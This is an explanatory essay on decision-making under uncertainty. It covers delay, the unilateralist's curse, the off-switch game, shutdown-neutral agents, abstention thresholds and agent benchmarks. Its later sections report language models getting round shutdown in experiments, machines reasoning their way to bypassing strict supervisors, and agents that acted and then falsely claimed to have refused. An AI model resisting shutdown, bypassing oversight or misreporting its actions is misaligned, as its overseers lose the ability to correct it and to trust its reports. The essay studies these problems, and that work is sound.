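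### Examining a particular delay

These averages cannot show whether a particular council is right to postpone a particular dam. A good first question is *what the council could learn that would change its choice*. For the dam, that means a finding that might lower the probability of success below 4/9. "Further study" is too vague to count. The holiday question shows how to check this without arithmetic, by imagining each possible result and saying what you would do. If you would make the same choice whatever the result, finding it out is no reason to wait.

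A council that can't name such a finding may still have a good reason to postpone, such as expecting its own preferences to change. Naming one is also only weak evidence that the delay is reasoned, because a reluctant council can invent a finding and people misjudge how they will react to news.

The council should also say when the finding will arrive. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, and if waiting has no other downside, it is worth waiting up to seven years to learn for certain how the dam would turn out. The better geologist's opinion is worth waiting three years for, but not four. If nobody can give a date, but a decisive survey has the same chance of arriving each year, the council should wait if that chance is at least about 10 percent and otherwise build now.

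If the survey is equally likely to arrive in any given year, the case for waiting is as good in the tenth year as in the first. A long delay therefore does not prove avoidance, although a survey that has not appeared in ten years is usually less likely to appear in the eleventh than the council first thought. It is more suspicious if the survey arrives on time and the council then asks for another one that it had never mentioned. This is easier to notice if the council wrote down at the start the finding it was waiting for and the date. The new request may still be honest, because surveys sometimes raise questions that nobody foresaw.

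Swapping the default can show whether it is influencing a judgement. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the best-known version of this method, the reversal test, in a 2006 paper about enhancing human abilities. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think so, they need to explain why the present level can't be improved. If they can't explain this, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

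Bostrom and Ord added a second version of their test for people who reply that change itself is harmful. Suppose silt is about to kill 10 tonnes of the valley's fish, and the council would add 10 tonnes to keep the stock at today's level. Suppose the silt later washes away and the stock starts rising towards 10 tonnes above that level. If the council wouldn't then remove the extra fish, it apparently thinks a larger stock is better, so it has some reason to add fish today even if no silt is coming.

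The council can imagine that the dam already stands and someone proposes to remove it. If nobody will ever learn more about its effects, and construction and demolition costs are left aside, a dam worth 2.8 is worth keeping if it exists and worth building if it doesn't. A council that would keep the dam but wouldn't build it is choosing whichever option is the default.

The swap can also raise a false alarm. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the dam brings either a yearly benefit of 1 or a yearly harm of 0.8, that the council will learn which in a year, and that removing the dam costs 2.

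| Starting point | Leave things as they are for a year | Change them now |
|---|---|---|
| No dam | 5.4 | 4.96 |
| Dam already there | 4.96 | 3.4 |

Here the council should leave things as they are in both cases, because it may have to reverse any change it pays for now. A council that can't rank the two options may also keep whichever it already has. Its inability to rank them would explain its answers, but wouldn't show that the present arrangement is better.

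Finally, the council can work out how much it would lose by waiting. If it is going to build anyway, it loses 0.28 by waiting one year and 0.76 by waiting three. It can also ask itself how much it would pay the builder to hold his offer open. If it expects to learn the whole truth within a year, it should be willing to pay up to 2.6. If it is happy to wait for free but wouldn't pay even 0.1, it probably doesn't expect to learn much.

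The harm a delay does is little evidence of the motive behind it, since people can put off a decision purely to avoid it when waiting does little harm, and can be right to wait even when it does a lot. Decision-makers may also underestimate the harm if it falls on other people. A council whose own offices have electricity may find it easy to wait another year, so the estimate should include the harm to households without electricity.

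## Letting someone else decide

Suppose that instead of one council, ten towns along the river could each build the dam without asking the others, and that all ten want what is best for the whole valley. The dam would do harm, but each town has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The valley therefore has about a 65 percent chance of getting a harmful dam.

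### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that if several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects them all, and each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if none of them is unusually foolish. The most optimistic agent decides the outcome, and that agent is probably too optimistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else valued the item at less. An EA Forum entry on the curse gives as examples leaks about weapons technologies, a single country using geoengineering against climate change, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

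The 65 percent figure depends on the towns making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same report, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful dam is only 10 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. The EA Forum entry lists three ways to follow it: decide by a group procedure, talk to the others first, or adopt a norm of going along with what the others believe or do. The choice of procedure matters a lot. Suppose five towns each have a geologist who is right 80 percent of the time, and the dam has the same odds and payoffs as before.

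| Rule | Chance of building a good dam | Chance of building a harmful dam | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any town that hears yes may build | nearly 100% | 67% | 3.85 |
| One town decides for all | 80% | 20% | 4.16 |
| A majority decides | 94% | 6% | 5.47 |
| All five must agree | 33% | nearly 0% | 1.97 |

Five towns acting separately do worse than one town deciding for all of them, even though they have five geologists instead of one. With ten towns, the expected value falls to 3.14.

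A town that can't talk to the others can still correct for the curse. Its decision to build matters only if no other town builds. If the others build whenever they hear yes, this means all four have heard no. With one yes and four noes, the probability that the dam pays off falls to about 2 percent, so the town should not build. But if every town reasons this way, none ever builds, and a town can no longer infer anything from the others' inaction. The towns would do better to agree beforehand on who decides.

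The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to conformity. If every town must agree, one mistaken no can stop a good dam, and the result is worse than the 2.8 from building without advice. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases the objection on history, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. However, the record may be a poor guide to acts that nobody can undo. Someone who publishes an unpopular theory against everyone's advice does little lasting harm if it is wrong, whereas the rabbits released in Australia are still there. The case for conformity is therefore strongest where one agent's mistake would be permanent, provided no single member can block the rest.

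### A machine with an off switch

An artificial agent that can act without permission is in a similar position to one of the towns. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a robot sent to fetch coffee to show why such an agent might not ask for permission. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it has no wish to survive.

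Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when such a machine would do better to let a person stop it. The machine's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "deferring", in the sense of handing over.)

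Suppose the machine is able to order the building of the dam. If it acts, the expected value is 2.8. If it proposes the dam to a person who knows what the dam is worth and chooses accordingly, the person will approve it when U is +10 and stop it when U is −8. Proposing therefore brings whichever is higher, U or 0, in each state, and its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, the higher of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than what the machine gets by acting or by switching itself off:

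E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Proposing is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Here the gain is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, which is also what perfect information about the dam was worth to the council. The two calculations are the same because the person's answer works like a geologist's report that is always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem about free information.

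The machine gains from waiting only because the person's answer is connected to the value of the dam. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the machine off while it waited, waiting would be worth half of 2.8, or 1.4. A machine that treats a person's use of the switch as random in the same way has no reason to allow it.

### People who make mistakes

If the person is wrong with probability e, whether the dam is good or harmful, then a good dam goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e. Proposing is then worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e, which is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 35 percent. The same threshold applied to geologists, whose opinions were useful to the council only if they were right at least 65 percent of the time.

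If a machine would otherwise build, asking a supervisor first can make things worse only when the supervisor refuses a good dam. A supervisor who never stops a good dam but lets 90 percent of harmful ones through still raises the expected value to 3.12, because she prevents some harm. One who stops every harmful dam but also 60 percent of good ones lowers it to 2.4. The machine therefore has a reason to bypass the strict supervisor but not the lax one.

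Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. At β = 5 she wrongly stops a good dam 12 percent of the time and wrongly approves a harmful one 17 percent of the time, so proposing is worth 4.75. For a dam a tenth of the size, the same person would be wrong about 45 percent of the time. Proposing the small dam is worth 0.18, compared with 0.28 for building it at once. The machine should therefore ask her about large matters and settle small ones itself, which is roughly what most employers want from their staff. But the model assumes that people judge best when the stakes are highest, and that may not hold for a large project whose effects are hard to understand.

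If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from proposing has a simple form:

gain = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules what the machine would have done by itself. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when her answers are more accurate. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

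### Machines that are too sure

The more certain the machine is, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate from the person.

| Machine's probability that the dam will pay off | Value of building without asking | Error rate below which proposing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | none |

A machine is sometimes right not to let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it will bypass the person in exactly the cases where it most needs correcting.

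A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but that makes the machine less useful. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, the designer has fixed the machine's estimate at 0.6, and the person errs 20 percent of the time. The machine will ask her, and the result will be worth 7.04 on average, compared with 8.2 if it acted without asking. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

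They also point out that in their game the person is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could disable the switch, learn the truth about the dam from a perfect survey and then decide, its expected value would be 6, compared with 5.08 if it deferred to a person who errs 10 percent of the time. So an uncertain machine has a reason to look for information, but it has a reason to accept supervision only if the supervisor is the best source of that information.

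The exceptions to Good's theorem also apply here. A machine that, like the cautious council, gave extra weight to bad outcomes might switch itself off rather than consult a person who is often wrong.

Who holds the switch also matters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if a system running a city's electrical grid let a single person decide to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. Giving the switch to several people brings back the problem of the five towns. If any one of five people can stop the dam, and each is right 80 percent of the time, proposing the dam is worth 1.97, so the machine would do better to build it without asking. If stopping it takes a majority, proposing it is worth 5.47.

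### When each side knows something the other does not

Even a perfectly rational person will make mistakes if she lacks information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. As before, the machine can always safely propose an action and let her decide if she has all the relevant information. It never needs to do so if it has all the relevant information itself. The difficult cases are those where each has only some of it.

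Suppose only the machine knows whether the rock is sound or weak, and only the person knows the state of the river. The six combinations below are equally likely, and each number is what the dam would be worth in that case.

| | Few fish | Many fish | A rare species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rock | +10 | +3 | −20 |
| Weak rock | +10 | −5 | −20 |

If the machine can communicate only by proposing, it should always propose the dam. The person will approve the dam if there are few fish and stop it if there is a rare species. If there are many fish, she can't tell whether the dam is worth +3 or −5, so she will stop it, and they will lose a good dam when the rock is sound. This plan is worth 3.33 on average. The machine can't improve on it by building whenever the rock is sound, because it might wipe out the rare species.

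Now suppose the person can first send one short message saying whether there is a rare species. If there isn't, the machine can build without asking when the rock is sound and propose the dam when the rock is weak. She will know that a proposal means weak rock, and will approve it only if there are few fish. The average rises to 3.83, the best possible with full information. Other messages could achieve the same result, but only if the machine stops proposing in some cases where it used to.

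Garber and colleagues prove in general that more information or communication never lowers what the two can expect to achieve together, but that limited communication can lead the machine to hand over less often. A designer who measures safety by how often a machine asks could therefore mistake better teamwork for a loss of control. The designer could also make the opposite mistake, because the plan depends on the message being accurate. If the person had overlooked the rare species and the rock was sound, the machine would now go ahead without giving her another chance to stop it.

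### When the person cannot rank the options

In all these versions the person has a complete ranking, even if she sometimes misreports it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person whose ranking is incomplete. In their version of the game, the person first compares various options, and the machine uses her answers to estimate her values. It then compares a new option with the status quo, and may adopt the new option, keep the status quo or let her choose.

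With a complete ranking, they get much the same results as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A machine that is sure of the person's values never hands the decision to someone who makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulated games in which the machine learned from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's values never handed over the decision, whereas machines that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

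Forcing a person to rank options she can't compare can make her look unreliable even when nothing is wrong with her judgement. The dam in the earlier example trades 10 tonnes of fish a year for 20 megawatts, with a tonne worth anything from one to three megawatts to her. If she has to answer yes or no, she may settle on a different figure each time, approving the dam when a tonne seems worth less than two megawatts and refusing it when it seems worth more. Suppose the machine concludes from her answers that the true figure is 1.9. By that figure the dam is worth a net 1 megawatt, so the machine treats each refusal as an error. If she refuses 40 percent of the time, proposing the dam is worth 0.6 and building it without asking is worth 1, so the machine builds it without asking.

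This matters in practice because developers usually train language models by having people choose between two answers, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". They would let people decline to rank, and have the machine learn several sets of values, such as one for power and one for fish. They prove that if the person is rational, handing the decision to this machine is never dominated, meaning that no other option is better on every set of values.

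This result is weaker than the earlier one, though they describe it as essentially restoring it. With a complete ranking, handing the decision to a rational person was best whenever the machine was uncertain, but now it is only not ruled out. In their model, a person who doesn't find the new option better keeps the status quo, so if the machine proposes the dam, the valley will stay as it is. If the machine builds without asking, there will be 20 more megawatts and 10 fewer tonnes of fish. Neither result is better on both counts, so building without asking isn't ruled out either.

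Benavoli and colleagues say that a machine in this position remains undecided and does nothing. But that requires an extra rule, much like Bewley's inertia, because the preferences alone don't imply it. Under a permissive rule like Levi's, the machine could build the dam, because building is best if a tonne of fish is worth less than two megawatts. Incomplete preferences remove a bad reason for the machine to bypass the person, but they don't give it a reason to consult her. A designer who wants the machine to consult the person has to add a separate rule.

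### Putting the shutdown command first

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues do add a rule. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's command to shut down or stay on, and considers how well they do the task only if they tie. Philosophers call such an ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters are the same.

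A large bonus for obeying would not guarantee obedience. Suppose obeying is worth 100 and each dam is worth 10. A machine that could build 11 dams by ignoring the command would then ignore it, and enough dams would outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would leave the machine unable to choose between two ways of obeying, since both would have infinite value. Ranking options by obedience first, and by the task only when they tie on obedience, avoids both problems.

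Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle, because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Even so, a machine that always put obeying shutdown first would abandon any task to reduce the risk of missing a shutdown command by one in a billion. Their model also takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover a machine that could talk the person out of giving it.

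### Having no preference about when to shut down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley includes that case in what he calls the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's proof that this is hard in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent plans ahead and cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

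Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between courses of events in which it shuts down at the same time, so that it prefers neither an earlier nor a later shutdown. Suppose somebody will press the shutdown button after either one year or five, with equal probability, and that the agent can do work worth 3 in one year or 15 in five. Jamming the button would guarantee it five years but reduce the total by 1. An agent that maximises expected utility would jam the button, because 14 is more than the average of 9 it could otherwise expect. Thornley's agent would compare only the five-year outcomes, where jamming the button leaves it with 14 instead of 15. It doesn't count the extra years as a gain, so it has no reason to jam the button.

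The agent's preferences between runs of different lengths need to be incomplete. If it were only indifferent, a small improvement to the longer run would make it prefer that run, whereas with incomplete preferences it can still lack a preference after the improvement. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the agent's preferences between runs of equal length make it useful, and its lack of preference between runs of different lengths should keep it from spending resources to avoid shutdown.

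To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators put them through the same task repeatedly and reduce the reward each time they choose a run of a length they have chosen before. The agents can then earn the most by varying the length at random while doing as well as possible at each. The researchers score the agents on two measures:

- *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length
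- *usefulness*, which is the share of the best possible result for the chosen length that the agent achieves on average

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural networks scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm.

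The researchers then gave the language models a kind of choice that was not in their training, in which the models could give something up to influence when they would shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the results.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

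The first row matters more than the second for a model that picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, even though the second looks much better. If a model had a 0.30 chance of interfering on each of ten independent occasions, it would have a 97 percent chance of interfering at least once. This is the problem of the ten towns again, but with one agent that gets ten chances. The tests also show that the models vary their choices, which is what the training rewarded, but they can't show that the models lack a preference about length, because people who choose at random may still have a ranking that they apply unreliably.

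### Whether the price is worth paying

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one, and can press a button to lengthen the game. An ordinary agent will always press it and collect 10. A neutral agent will lengthen the game half the time and average 5.5, yet it will get the maximum usefulness score because the measure judges it separately at each length. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would collect about 500 fewer on average than the ordinary one. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

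The loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs. If people decide when to start and stop it, neutrality does little harm. It would do more harm in a machine that has to keep itself going, such as a pump controller at a remote dam. If the controller's power supply began to fail, a neutral controller would have no reason to put any effort into repairing it, so somebody else would have to.

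Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify such losses. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that would prefer to keep running might still stop when asked, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. The off-switch game relies on the second reason, which has the same weakness here, because it may not stop a machine that is already very confident. If the machine initially thinks the dam has a 0.6 probability of paying off, a request to stop from somebody who is right 80 percent of the time lowers that to 0.27, and the machine should stop. If it starts at 0.99, the same request lowers it only to 0.96, and the machine will carry on.

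The experiments so far don't settle how often machines would ignore such requests. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the figure fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. That suggests the resistance came more from confusion about conflicting instructions than from a settled preference for staying on. Still, a machine that needs careful wording before it will stop is unreliable in an emergency. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's experiment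 used a single task with nothing important at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test many more situations by turning recorded agent runs into shutdown tests.

Thornley's proposal must also withstand money pumps. An agent might protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. But once it has given up a short run for a long one, it will refuse another short run slightly worse than the first, just as it would if it preferred to keep running.

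## Setting the point at which a model abstains or asks

In the off-switch game, a machine decides whether to let a person overrule it. Most language models face a simpler choice between answering a question and responding "I don't know", and somebody has to decide how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow solved this problem for pattern-recognition machines in 1970. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong one 1, and abstaining d. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer only if 1 − p is no greater than d:

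answer if p ≥ 1 − d

If the loss from abstaining is a tenth of the loss from an error, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, half the loss from abstaining. At 0.8 it is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. The threshold depends only on the losses, so a weak model and a strong one doing the same job should use the same threshold, and the weak one will abstain more often.

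If the two possible errors lead to different losses, there are two thresholds, as in Wald's test. Suppose a firm would charge 2 to tell the council for certain whether the dam will pay off. If p is the probability that it will, the council should build when the expected loss from building, 8(1 − p), is below 2, which means p is above 0.75. It should give up the dam when the expected loss from giving it up, 10p, is below 2, which means p is below 0.2. It should hire the firm when p is between 0.2 and 0.75, which includes the council's own estimate of 0.6.

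A model with a lower confidence threshold answers more questions and makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels (0.98, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5), and is right exactly as often as its confidence implies.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Questions answered | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost if d = 0.1 | Total cost if d = 0.2 |
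|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20 | 0.4 | 2% | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1.4 | 3.5% | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 4.4 | 7.3% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 10.4 | 13% | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20.4 | 20.4% | 20.4 | 20.4 |

The total loss is lowest at the threshold given by Chow's rule, but a designer who looked at the average error rate could easily miss it. If a model answered 60 questions, it would be wrong on 15 percent of the last 20, and abstaining on those would reduce the total loss by 1. Yet its error rate over all 60 would be only 7.3 percent, which looks safe when d is 0.1. Because d varies between uses, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend comparing models over the whole range of thresholds instead of at a single one.

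The model in this example is *calibrated*, meaning that of all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right. For a threshold to help, the model also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that had the same confidence of 0.796, its average accuracy, in every answer would still be calibrated, but with d at 0.1 it would abstain on all 100 questions, for a total loss of 10 instead of 7.4.

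### Handing a question to someone who may also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining. But if the model defers, meaning it hands the question to someone else, the loss depends on how well that person answers. *Learning to defer*, an approach Madras and colleagues set out in 2018, takes this into account. The model should hand over a question only if its own expected loss is greater than the other person's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

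Suppose a model can pass questions about the dam to an engineer, and asking her costs 0.05.

| Question | Model's chance of being right | Engineer's chance of being right | Cost of answering | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the rock hold? | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| How much silt will the river carry? | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The model should answer the question about the rock itself and hand over the question about silt, even though its confidence is higher on the silt question. A rule based only on the model's confidence would hand over the rock question first.

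The engineer's overall record is a poor guide because she will see only the questions the model hands over. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time in general may be right much less often on those. Learning to defer therefore trains the part that answers and the part that hands over together, so that the model can focus on questions the expert tends to get wrong. As Lin and colleagues recount, Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training methods based on the model's confidence can miss the best division of labour even with unlimited data. Their method treats "hand over" as one more answer the model can learn to choose.

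Sometimes a request is ambiguous and only the user can clarify it, as when she asks for "the pump report" and there are two. If the model is instead unsure of a fact, the user may not know it either, in which case asking her wastes her time. One proposal is to pick the question whose answer would most narrow down what the user wants, and to ask it only if the expected gain outweighs the interruption. This resembles the value of information but can differ from it, because an answer may reveal a lot about what she wants, such as which of eight fonts she prefers, without making the report much more useful to her.

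### Tests that reward guessing

A model that abstains at the right point can still do badly in a test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps to explain why language models still "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in the autumn.

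Kalai and colleagues begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They consider a quiz in which the model must tell true statements from errors, with equal numbers of each. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this quiz, as long as there are far more possible errors than truths and the model's probabilities roughly match the text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

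Further training could remove such errors, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, they set d at 1, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. A model that picked a random birthday for each of 1,000 strangers would get about 3 right and 997 wrong, but it would still score higher than one that always answered "I don't know".

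They would change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would leave all the others rewarding guesses. A penalty for wrong answers can put the threshold wherever the tester wants it. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". A model with confidence p then expects

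p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 9, a model that says "I don't know" does 1 point worse than one that is right, while a model that is wrong does 10 points worse. That is Chow's rule with d at 0.1.

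On the 100 questions in the earlier table, a model that answers everything scores 79.6 points under the usual scoring, and one that answers only the 40 questions it is most confident about scores 38.6. With the penalty, their scores are −104 and 26. The test instructions have to include the penalty, because the right threshold for answering depends on it.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that developers respond to these scores, but they don't test this by experiment. Developers also use right-or-wrong scores directly as rewards in training, however, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that these often make models worse calibrated and more likely to give false answers on other subjects. The paper proposes that the model state its confidence along with its answer, and that a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if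 wrong), be subtracted from its reward. If the model has a 0.3 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 when it states that confidence and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when it claims to be certain. The model still gains by answering, but it now reports its actual confidence, so each user can set her own threshold for accepting an answer, depending on how bad a wrong answer would be for her compared with no answer.

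### When a refusal comes too late

A model that only answers questions can abstain at the last moment without doing harm, but an agent (a model that uses software tools to book, buy, send or delete things) may already have acted by then. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel her flight and book a window seat on the next one. Her current seat is worth 5 to her, a window seat on the next flight is worth 6, and there is a 0.7 chance that one is free. If the agent cancels first and finds no window seat, she is left without a flight, even if the agent honestly reports the problem, so her expected value is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If it checks first, she keeps her old seat when no window seat is free, and her expected value is 4.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7.

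*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recognise that they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings. The tasks in each pair differ only by one of eight kinds of change to the request, the setting or the tools. The change turns a task the agent should do into one it should decline or ask about.

| Reason not to act | When the agent can notice it | Average share of pairs right |
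|---|---|---|
| The request leaves out something the agent needs | Before acting | 51% |
| The request could mean more than one action | Before acting | 39% |
| The requirements contradict each other | Before acting | 33% |
| The possible harm is out of proportion to the request | Before acting | 36% |
| No available tool can do the job | Before acting | 67% |
| A tool fails | During the work | 56% |
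| Sources disagree | During the work | 28% |
| A danger comes to light | During the work | 55% |

Each pair contains one task the agent should do and one it should decline, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that acts at random with probability a, regardless of the task, gets a(1 − a) of the pairs right on average, which is at most a quarter. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it did anything it shouldn't have. Another language model judges whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal or a request for clarification, so stopping without explanation doesn't count as abstaining.

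The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. The average was 45.7 percent. The models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1 percent of those they should have declined.

Models' ability to do tasks was largely independent of their ability to abstain. If the two abilities were unrelated, models with those averages would get about 48 percent of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual figure. Within each model, the correlation between passing one task in a pair and passing the other was −0.10 on average. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

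Some of the difference between models' scores may reflect where each model sets its threshold for acting. A model that is more willing to act will do more of the proper tasks and decline fewer of the others, even if it is no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have done and 65.4 percent of those it should have declined, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5 and 79.0 percent. If failing to decline is ten times as bad as failing to do a proper task, Opus is the better choice when more than about 9 percent of requests should be declined. That share is half in the benchmark and probably much smaller in most real jobs.

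The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have released others since. Abstaining improved in some model families and got worse in others, so a newer model's success at ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do on this test.

The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. The judge classed 63 percent of responses as refusals in tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62 percent in tasks that only required a report. Under Hill's theory, an agent should require more confidence when more is at stake, and these models don't seem to have done so.

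The agents abstained in 59.9 percent of the cases where they should have. In another 17.8 percent they held back without saying so, and in 19.7 percent they neither held back nor refused. In the remaining 2.6 percent, 115 cases, they acted and then claimed to have refused. This failure is rare but particularly dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for the damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it much more often, in around one in ten of the tasks that involved a change. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough.

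In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 percent of failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. A better threshold would do little for an agent that continues despite seeing a warning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that doesn't rely on the agent noticing the problem. Under this proposal, a checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or nobody has authorised the action. It then sends the matter for clarification, further checking or a decision by someone else.

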